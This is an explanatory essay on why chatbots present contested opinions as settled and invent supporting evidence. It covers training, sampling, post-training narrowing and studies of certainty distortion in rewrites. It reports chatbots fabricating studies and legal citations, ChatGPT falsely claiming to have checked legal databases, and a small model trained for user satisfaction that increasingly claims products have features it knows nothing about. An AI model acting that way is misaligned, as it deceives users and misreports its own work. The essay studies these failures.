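# Why chatbots state opinions as facts and invent evidence for them

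## The two failures, and how a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It uses a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from a very large collection of text which words tend to follow which. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer many questions correctly, but they also fail in two ways that are hard to spot from the answer alone. Sometimes a chatbot presents one view of a disputed matter as settled, and sometimes it supports an answer with a study, a quotation or an event that does not exist. The two failures often occur in the same reply.

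In an invented example, a reader asks a chatbot which English translation of a little-read Portuguese poet is the most faithful. The chatbot replies that Margaret Ellery's is, that it is "widely regarded" as the best, and that a 2009 study in a comparative literature journal compared the existing translations line by line and found hers the closest to the original. In this example, Ellery and her book are real, but the chatbot made up the study.

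Whether Ellery's version is "the most faithful" depends on what it should be faithful to. A translator can keep the literal sense and lose the metre, or keep the metre and bend the sense, and people who know both languages well will rank the versions differently depending on which loss they mind more. That makes this a *contested claim*, one on which informed people disagree, either because the evidence is open or because the claim rests on values or taste. Ellery's version may well be excellent, but the reply states a judgement as a fact. It lacks *attribution*, which means saying whose view or finding a claim is, and a *hedge*, a word or phrase that marks doubt or limits a claim ("may", or "if literal sense matters most to you"). Leaving both out raises the reply's *expressed certainty*, or how sure it sounds to a reader, whatever the model's own probabilities are.

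"Widely regarded" is a claim about what other people think. Someone could test it by collecting reviews, but nobody has shown it to be true, and a poet with few readers may not have enough critics to form a wide opinion. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes phrases like "widely considered" and "many experts say" as weasel words, which sound authoritative but give the reader nothing to verify. Writers usually use weasel words to avoid committing themselves, but in the Ellery reply the phrase makes the judgement firmer, because it looks like attribution even though it names nobody.

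The 2009 study is a *fabrication*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a *hallucination* as a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something as evidence, such as a study, a quotation, an event or a detail of an image. The term does not imply intent. The invented study is probably the most harmful part of the reply, because a real line-by-line comparison would have justified the rest of it.

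### From training to a finished sentence

Developers build a chatbot's model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable in future. OpenAI points out that the text has no true-or-false labels, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Pretraining therefore treats a mistaken sentence about the poet the same way as a correct one.

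The result is the *base model*, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant using example answers, human preferences between answers, and scored tasks. This stage affects how often the model hedges. It also affects *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. OpenAI argues that the usual grading rewards guessing. Post-training can also strengthen *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

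When a question arrives, the model computes a probability for each word-piece, or *token*, that could come next. The program then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, a step engineers call *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. The program doesn't check a catalogue of journals at any point in this loop, so it produces the year 2009 and the name of the journal the same way it produces the word "the".

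Because a chatbot draws its words partly by chance, the same question can get different answers. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of the team, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. A reader who had asked once would have seen only one of them.

The probabilities inside the model carry information about how likely its answers are to be right, but the reader sees only the words. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated or internal confidence matches how often its answers are right. A well-calibrated model is right about seven times in ten when its confidence is 70 per cent.

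Many chatbots now use *retrieval*, in which the system fetches documents, for example by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. This makes it easier to ground the reply. A statement is *grounded* when evidence that the system actually had supports it. Retrieval does not guarantee grounding, because the model still writes the reply one piece at a time and can write things the documents don't support.

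### Why a grounded sentence and an invented one look alike

Grounding depends on where a sentence came from, which may not be apparent from its wording. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with people instead of models, by having them answer questions whose answers they don't know. Asked about the contribution rules for a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, a respondent invented a flat 15 per cent tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts at 65, using the right vocabulary of contributions, distributions and adjusted gross income. Asked about GROUP BY, a command in the database language SQL that gathers rows into groups, a respondent wrongly described splitting a query into parallel parts, but covered the clause, its mechanism and its usage in the same order as a correct explanation would. These answers show that a false explanation can have the same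 form as a true one, though they aren't evidence of how often models produce such explanations, since people wrote them.

Changing a single word can make a sentence false without making it read any worse. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can detect errors in scientific text, includes a passage with "your RNA" where the original had "your DNA". Clumsy writing won't reveal a model's errors either, because spelling and brackets follow regular patterns and, as OpenAI notes, large models rarely get them wrong.

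The reader needs some other way to decide what to believe. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five methods people use to judge unfamiliar sources and finds that chatbots frustrate all of them to some degree. One method is to trust an established authority, but a chatbot can imitate an authority without having consulted anything. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the opinions existed, it claimed to have looked them up in legal databases, which it could not access.

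People also judge what someone knows by how they talk. Someone who talks like a physicist usually knows some physics, because it is hard to learn the language without learning some of the content. But a language model can sound like an expert without knowing the subject. The 2009 study would get past a careful reader because it sounds like something a scholar would cite.

The plausibility of an answer's content is a better guide, though only for rejecting claims. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label from philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name alone that this is wrong. Plausibility is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the chatbot gives no reliable signal of whether it is reporting or guessing.

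Another habit, which Magnus calls calibration (in a different sense from the one above), is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, because it would be an odd coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could give a pretty good account of the much-discussed argument from inductive risk and then a terrible one of the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis.

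The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the reader little better off, which seems too pessimistic. If the replies give three different titles for the same dissertation, the reader has good reason to believe none of them. Agreement between replies is much weaker evidence that they are right, since the same error can recur. Magnus also ran his trials on ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, though the point about style does not depend on the version. A chatbot that links to the pages it retrieved at least lets the reader open them.

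What the reader has to check depends on what has gone wrong. The Ellery reply, or a slightly different one, could contain any of four faults:

| Fault | In the translation example | What a check turns up |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | The reply dates Ellery's book to 1987, and it came out in 1994 | A library catalogue settles the matter |
| An unattributed opinion | "The most faithful" version | No catalogue can settle it; the reader has to ask whose judgement it is, and by what standard |
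| A real source that does not support the claim | A genuine 2009 article on the poet's metre that never compares translations | The article exists, so only reading it reveals the problem |
| A source that does not exist | The 2009 line-by-line study | A search finds no such article, though the journal may be real |

These faults can occur independently. Ellery's translation might be the closest to the literal sense, in which case the chatbot cited a nonexistent study for a true statement. An unattributed opinion need not be false, so a count of false statements will miss it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that most papers on hallucination measure a single error rate without distinguishing between types of error.

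### The dispute over names

Researchers have not agreed on what "hallucination" means, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This answer contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world. The paper proposes defining hallucination as inaccurate modelling of a world, where the inaccuracy appears in the output. Under this definition, someone must still specify which world the answer should match.

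Others dislike the word itself because it suggests that the system perceives something. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that such language humanises chatbots and may shift blame away from the people who build and use them. In one study of researchers' views, 40.46 per cent preferred "fabrication". Some prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false story that fills a gap in someone's knowledge with no intent to deceive. That term describes the 2009 study rather well, but it also suggests that something unusual happens when the model gets things wrong, when in fact the same word-by-word procedure produces its true answers.

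The most combative proposal is "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in *On Bullshit* (1986). A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it is true. They distinguished "hard" bullshit, which misleads people about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which is only indifferent to the truth, and were most confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Magnus takes a similar view, because a chatbot has a model of discourse but no independent model of the world. *The Polite Liar* (2025) traces the indifference to training on human preferences, which reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". This last claim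 goes too far, because a person rating answers can notice an error and mark it down.

Routledge (2025) replies in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that Frankfurt was making a moral charge that requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to their truth, but nobody calls that bullshit. He also denies that the models are indifferent in any useful sense. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the likeliest word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. The comparison works less well for a poet about whom people have written very little, because the training text contains much less accurate information to make the true word the likeliest.

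Magnus discusses Othello-GPT, a model trained only on records of Othello games, which formed an internal representation of the board. He answers that in a chatbot any such representation would sit inside a much larger model of discourse, which can distort it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that trains classifiers to sort statements into true and false using only a model's internal states. If such signals exist, "no relation to truth" is too strong, but these signals do not necessarily control what the model writes.

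Liang and colleagues tried to measure that gap. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it claims the statement is true. An index near 0 means the model's claims follow its internal belief, so a false claim is more like an honest mistake. An index near 1 means claims and belief are nearly unrelated. In a simulated shop, they compared Llama-3-8b, a small model, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9 per cent of the time before this training and 84.5 per cent of the time after. They concluded that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it.

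One small model in a simulated shop is weak evidence of how large the effect is in current chatbots. But if training can change the degree of indifference this much, the Glasgow argument goes too far in applying one label to everything a chatbot writes, and Routledge dismisses the charge too quickly. The index also has a limitation that matters for the Ellery reply. It applies only to statements that are true or false, and "the most faithful translation" may be neither until someone specifies what it should be faithful to.

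## How one side of a disputed question becomes the answer

Suppose the Portuguese poet from the earlier example has two English translators. Margaret Ellery keeps the literal sense, her rival keeps the metre, and critics have argued for both. Each judgement came from someone in particular, such as a newspaper reviewer, a translator defending her own choices, a student on a forum, or a publisher trying to sell copies. The chatbot's reply gave one of these judgements without saying who had made it.

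Opinions start to be separated from the people who hold them in pretraining. If a critic's name appears near the sentence "Ellery's is the most faithful version", the model can learn that this critic says such things. But often the name is at the top of a long page, or a blog has repeated the judgement without it. The model then learns the sentence as something people in general write about the poet. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues write in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) that models learn a great deal in pretraining but are often "oblivious to the source(s)" of it.

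Chatbots still link opinions to the kinds of people who hold them, though weakly. A chatbot asked how a strict literalist would rank the two versions can usually give a passable answer. But people usually ask without specifying whose view they want, so the most likely continuation is often a judgement attributed to no one.

### One view, the commoner view, or both

Suppose 60 per cent of the passages that take a side favour Ellery (view A), 40 per cent favour her rival (view B), and the model has learned exactly these proportions. A thousand readers then ask which version is the most faithful. The program could answer them in three ways.

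| How the program answers | What 1,000 readers hear | What a reader learns by asking five times |
|---|---|---|
| It samples one view | About 600 hear only A, about 400 hear only B | Both views turn up about 91 per cent of the time |
| It always gives the commoner view | All 1,000 hear only A | Nothing new |
| It reports the split | All 1,000 hear both | The first reply already showed the dispute |

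Sampling keeps the 60/40 split between views A and B across all readers, but a reader who asks once sees only one view. Someone who gets B can't tell that A is more common. Asking several times helps, because five replies all give the same view only 9 per cent of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵).

When views split 60 to 40, a chatbot that always gives the more common view hides the other completely, and it would do the same at 51 to 49. This policy is still sensible for some questions. If exactly one of the two views is right, and the more common one has a 60 per cent chance of being right, then always giving it is right 60 per cent of the time. Sampling, which means giving each view as often as it is likely to be right, is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a developer who rewards correct single answers has a good reason to push a model towards the more common view, but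 this does harm when the model also does it on questions of taste.

The 60 per cent figure for the two translations counts passages, not critics, and fifty bookshops may have copied one publisher's blurb. Reporting the split as "Sixty per cent of critics prefer Ellery" would therefore be a new false claim. A good reply would name a critic or two on each side and say what standard each applies, but that requires information about who said what, which the model retains only weakly.

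### How post-training narrows the spread

The model doesn't keep its 60/40 proportions, because post-training changes them. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to score replies as those people would. Training then makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. If training found the best possible trade-off between the two, the odds of view A against view B would become:

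new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two views and β is the strength of the penalty. The old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If A's reward is higher than B's by twice β, the new odds are about 11 to 1, and A appears in 92 per cent of replies. With the same rewards and half the penalty, A appears in almost 99 per cent. A modest preference among raters can therefore make the replies nearly unanimous. Asking again also becomes a less reliable way to detect the dispute, because at 92 per cent, five replies all agree about two times in three.

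*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested this kind of narrowing by training models towards one perspective. More training steps, or a weaker penalty, made that perspective more dominant in the default answer. They also made the models harder to steer towards other perspectives, so a user who asked for the other side would be less likely to get a good account of it. Both effects appeared with RLHF, with imitation of example answers, and with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The experiment is good evidence that training can narrow a model in this way, but it doesn't show how far this has happened in any particular product, because companies train commercial chatbots on a mix of objectives and the experiment deliberately isolated one.

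View A can gain probability even if raters don't prefer it on its merits. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling in 2025, blame a *typicality bias*. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their account, raters tend to favour replies to which the base model already gives a high probability, even among equally correct replies. One can add this bias to the formula by giving each view a bonus of α times the logarithm of its old probability. The odds of view A then become 1.5 raised to the power 1 + α/β. Even if no rater has any opinion about the poet, view A rises from 60 to 69 per cent when α equals β, and to 88 per cent when α is four times β.

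Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias, because a reward model that matched the raters perfectly would have it too. Raters may well prefer familiar phrases, but it is less clear whether they prefer the more familiar side of an argument as much.

Disagreement among raters causes a separate problem. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 independent human judgements for each item. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched the human ratings less closely on replies that divided the raters, even when the overall quality of the replies was similar. Jiang and colleagues think current methods tend to assume a single shared notion of quality. If ten of the 25 raters prefer the metrical version and the reward model learns only that the literal one wins, training treats a disputed preference as settled.

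Still, narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the spread they should match, depending on the model and the data. Training on examples with the right spread can correct both too little variety and too much. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the usual objectives do concentrate probability on a few preferred replies, and lists methods that resist this, such as keeping good but rare replies when selecting training data. How a model handles a 60/40 dispute therefore depends a lot on what its developers chose to reward.

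### How uniform the answers are

Researchers noticed the one-sidedness early. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) tested models on 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rate of over 99 per cent, though the American public was far from unanimous about him. The model reproduced the dominant view of certain groups and left out even the disagreement within those groups. It has since been retired, and its figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but it is a real example of the second row of the table.

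Jiang and colleagues studied uniformity on a larger scale, drawing 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, with settings that allow plenty of randomness. They compared the replies using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are similar in meaning. The highest possible similarity score is 1, and unrelated replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

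In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The replies seemed to form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) rechecked this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and dispute much of it. Replies to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still passed the 0.8 mark. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains after the correction, but much less than the raw figures suggest. Nobody had measured how similar different people's replies would be, either. The "weaver" group was also small, making up 3.3 per cent of the replies that Jiang's team had shared.

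The river metaphor still dominates. It appeared in 90.2 per cent of the replies that Jiang's team had shared and in 80.5 per cent of 750 new replies from 15 more recent models. Replies concentrated heavily on this one metaphor, while many others appeared rarely, which looks rather like what happens to a 60/40 dispute after post-training. In the new set, 132 replies offered several metaphors instead of choosing one, and most of these came from five of the models. So some current systems do answer as in the table's third row, at least when the request is harmless.

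If the alternatives still turn up occasionally by themselves, a prompt can bring them out, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased variety. One such prompt is Verbalized Sampling. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and the program then picks from the list according to those probabilities. A reader asking about the translations could request several rankings and how common each is.

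Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did no better than simply asking for many answers, and sometimes did worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8 per cent coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6 per cent. A reader could also easily mistake a "0.35" beside a critical opinion for a survey result, when the model predicted that number like the rest of the text in its reply.

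This evidence has limited bearing on disputes, because more than half of the requests Jiang and colleagues drew from asked for creative writing. Someone who reads "time is a river" for the fortieth time is bored but not misled.

### Looking for contested claims without hedges

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tests this more directly. The paper presents a way to search for patterns in a model's behaviour without mistaking a few odd examples for a pattern. One of its five tasks was to find kinds of contested question that a model answers without any hedging.

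In the search, Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a kind of topic and claim, wrote a batch of 20 ordinary questions about it, and sent them to gpt-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model. A program counted the answers that contained no word from a list of hedges. Gemini then ran a statistical test of whether such answers made up more than 33 per cent, and either pursued the idea or dropped it. It could ask up to 600 questions in all. Afterwards, a fresh copy of Gemini tried to reproduce every finding with 100 new questions.

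The paper's own search method found about 12 patterns per run on average, and 11.7 of them held up. So there are identifiable kinds of disputed question on which at least a third of gpt-4o-mini's answers express no doubt. With a weaker method, in which the investigator spread its questions evenly over a fixed list of categories, it claimed about two patterns per run and none held up. This fits a model that hedges reasonably often across a broad subject but fails to on narrower topics within it. When the investigator instead asked gpt-4o-mini to describe its own behaviour, it claimed 7.5 patterns per run, and fewer than one held up. Users therefore have little reason to rely on a chatbot's answer when they ask whether it tends to overstate things.

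The measure is crude. An answer that argues one side for five paragraphs counts as hedged if it includes a single "may", while one that says "historians disagree" and sets out two accounts might count as unhedged, depending on the word list. The 33 per cent threshold is a choice, based on the assumption that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67 per cent of the time. A chatbot can also remove hedges that were in its source, which is a separate fault.

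The largest difficulty is that a language model decided which topics were contested. The examples in its instructions included what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies and whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body. The first is a safe example of a contested topic. But a nutrition scientist who thinks the trials have settled the second would call an unhedged answer correct and mark down the hedged one.

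### When the second side is the mistake

That scientist's complaint is about the opposite problem, which journalists call *false balance*, where a question with one good answer is presented as having two sides. If view B in the 60/40 example were that vaccines cause autism, sampling would misinform 400 of 1,000 readers, and always giving the more common view would misinform nobody. Reporting the split would tell all 1,000 about a dispute among informed people that doesn't exist. The ranking of the three policies reverses even though the proportions in the text stay the same, so the proportions can't determine which policy to use. The model also has to distinguish questions that informed people dispute from questions that have one good answer.

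It is hard to classify a question as settled or disputed, because someone has to decide which people are informed enough for their disagreement to count. For the translations, that might mean people who read Portuguese well, though a poet who reads none may have something to say about metre. Some questions are settled among specialists but bitterly disputed in public. Others become settled or disputed after the model's training data ends. A group with enough money or time can also fill the web with text that makes a question look more doubtful than it is, and a model trained on that text will learn the false doubt along with the real doubt.

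Many questions also combine facts with value judgments. The answer to "Should the minimum wage go up?" depends partly on what happens to employment, which researchers can measure but still dispute, and partly on how to weigh one worker's raise against another's lost hours, which no measurement can settle. A reply that hedges both parts equally is nearly useless. A better reply would state what the studies agree on and where they differ, and leave the weighing to the reader.

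One response is to train models to give a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this by rewarding replies that cover the different viewpoints people hold. It reports that fairly small models can learn to do so, and that they outperform an earlier system built for the purpose. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. For the minimum wage or the translations, this seems clearly better than giving only a verdict. But an acceptable opinion isn't necessarily supported by evidence, and if a false belief is common enough to fall inside the window, this training may reward a model for including it.

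Training against a count of hedges can fail in the same way. If a chatbot put "may" into every reply, the DeepMind search would find nothing, but the chatbot would be telling parents that vaccines may not cause autism. Whether false certainty or false doubt is worse depends on the question. A reader who wrongly hears that a translation is the best loses very little, while false doubt about a vaccine can harm a child's health. On abortion or the death penalty, the flat answer is probably the more serious fault, because the same chatbot may be giving it to millions of people who have to settle the matter by voting. It makes sense to set the level of caution by the type of question instead of using one level for everything.

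### Keeping the claim apart from the claimant

A chatbot can use attribution to mention both sides of a dispute without treating them as equal. For example, it can write "Some campaigners claim that vaccines cause autism, and large studies have found no link". To write such sentences reliably, a model has to distinguish "A asserts x" from "x is true".

*Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested a related skill in 15 models using KaBLE, a set of about 13,000 questions. In one task, the model is told that a person believes something and asked whether that person believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. When a false belief belonged to someone else ("James believes that p"), the models were right 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.4 per cent when the user stated it in the first person ("I believe that p"). In the first-person case, they often went wrong by correcting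 the belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it. A 2025 version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* extended the test to 24 models.

KaBLE measures how models handle a *user's* belief, not how they voice their own opinions, so a model with a perfect score could still call Ellery's version the most faithful without saying who thinks so. Correcting a false belief is also often what a user needs, and it is at least the opposite of sycophancy. The useful result is that the models could keep a belief separate from the truth when the believer was James, but often failed when the believer was "I". This suggests that the separation is a habit tied to certain wordings rather than one they apply everywhere.

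Khalifa and colleagues tried to train a model to cite the documents it learned from. They attached an identifier to each document, trained the model to associate the identifier with the document's content, and then trained it to cite the identifier when asked. This worked with little loss in the model's general ability to predict text, but the documents were synthetic, and the real web is much messier.

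*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious method. Its main aim is to stop AI systems from picking up human drives by imitating human writing, but it also applies to opinions. Before training, a program would rewrite the raw text into two kinds of statement. It would turn most ordinary sources into records that someone claimed x, with the author, venue and date where known. It would use the plain form "x" only for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The model would then learn to estimate how probable x is, given everything that people have claimed and instruments have recorded.

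Under this scheme, the system would try to explain the 60/40 split instead of reproducing it in its replies. If fifty copies of one blurb account for most of the passages in favour of Ellery, they are evidence of copying and almost no evidence about the translation. With vaccines, the system could accurately predict that many people will assert a link and still give the link a very low probability. Every statement in the system must be either true or false, so it could include "this reviewer called Ellery's version the most faithful" but not the bare claim "Ellery's version is the most faithful".

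Bengio and colleagues describe what the rewriting program must achieve but don't supply a finished one. They acknowledge that the resulting estimates can be wrong if the data are sparse or the starting assumptions are bad, and they require that nobody has selected the data to mislead. The data on a little-read poet will certainly be sparse. The program would also have to identify who made each judgement, and the publisher's blurb on fifty bookshop pages probably has no name on it.

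## How doubt drops out of the wording

A chatbot can make an open question sound settled by choosing one view from several, or by leaving out the caution when it rewrites a cautious sentence. People ask for such rewriting when they want a summary of a paper, a plain version of a medical report or a tidier paragraph.

Suppose researchers ask 80 office workers to keep a diary of their meals and headaches, then write, "In these 80 workers, our results suggest that skipping breakfast may cause headaches." Five small edits turn this sentence into the flat claim that skipping breakfast causes headaches.

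| Wording | What the edit removed |
|---|---|
| In these 80 workers, our results suggest that skipping breakfast may cause headaches | Nothing yet |
| Our results suggest that skipping breakfast may cause headaches | The people the finding covers |
| Research suggests that skipping breakfast may cause headaches | The attribution, so that one team's study sounds like a body of research |
| Research shows that skipping breakfast may cause headaches | The gap between the evidence and the conclusion |
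| Research shows that skipping breakfast causes headaches | The possibility that it doesn't |
| Skipping breakfast causes headaches | Any sign that the claim rests on a study, which a reader could look up |

An editor could defend any one of these edits as a way to save words, but the last version expresses more certainty than 80 diaries can support. A check that only compares the topic and the claim would miss this, because all six versions link the same two things. A check for truth would miss it too if skipping breakfast really does cause headaches.

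### Measuring certainty before and after

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models change the certainty of a text when they should only reword it. They call this *certainty distortion*. If c is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change in one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

and a model's certainty distortion is the share of its rewrites in which δ is not zero. The measure counts shifts in both directions and ignores their size.

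Nobody can measure c directly from a text, and programs that score one sentence at a time were too insensitive. One gave 0.997 to a finding that "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version that used "strongly support" instead. The team therefore had another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts side by side, without labels showing which was the original. It chose one of five options, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then compared the texts again in the opposite order. If the two verdicts favored different texts, the team counted the pair as a tie.

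The team used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which it picked because they expressed doubt. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of a New York Times journalist, and the X-ray sentences in simpler language. The table shows what percentage of rewrites sounded more certain than the original and what percentage sounded less certain.

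| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

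Rewriting in a news style changed the stated certainty the most. One paper described studies that "provide evidence" growth factors could make an amputation wound regenerate. gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence", but Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered", which removes the hedge and replaces a particular team with scientists in general.

On the scientific findings, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, every model except Llama raised certainty more often than it lowered it. This could be partly because a doubtful sentence has more certainty to gain than to lose. To allow for that, the team compared equally large groups of the most doubtful and the most confident originals. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75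 per cent of the most doubtful scientific findings and lowered that of 20 to 50 per cent of the most confident ones, so the originals' starting certainty doesn't explain the whole difference.

The team also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With X-ray reports it kept growing, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20 per cent after one round to 40 per cent after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason the change continued, because there were more hedges to remove in each round.

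### How much weight the figures can bear

People agree only weakly on which of two sentences sounds more certain. The team checked its judge model against 129 people, whose ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge model matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a group of readers. But in an early trial on 100 pairs that should have sounded about equally certain, it found a difference in 13 and rated the rewrite as more certain in nine of those. Some of the shifts in the table are probably noise of this kind.

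Most of the shifts in certainty are also slight. When the team counted only those that the judge model rated as clear, distortion in news-style rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 per cent, although four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. By the ordinary measure, distortion was 23.9 per cent in news versions of the same findings by human writers. Those writers had different information and aims, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that the models do more than copy journalists' habits.

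Most of the five models are small, but larger models from the same companies have the problem too. In news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 per cent of findings, Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 46.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1 per cent of findings and lowered it in about twice as many, but on the X-ray sentences it mostly raised it. Models commonly raise certainty, but whether they do depends on the model and the task.

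Shortening explains only part of the effect. Hedges are easy words to cut, but several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models are more likely to strengthen claims they already "believe" and found no meaningful link. They don't settle on a cause. Models may have learned the conventions of news writing in pretraining, or post-training may have rewarded confident answers because raters prefer them.

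Adding three instructions (to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate and to preserve the degree of certainty) cut distortion from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent in news style and from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent in paraphrase. The last instruction roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty across hundreds of rewrites, but a patient who reads only one can still be misled by an error in either direction.

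### Summaries that widen a finding

A summary can keep "suggests" and still claim too much if it drops the limits on who or what the finding covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it referred to a whole category without specifying how many of its members the claim covered ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result into the present tense, or recommended an action.

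One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took other treatments. The trial found no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a doctor would want to know.

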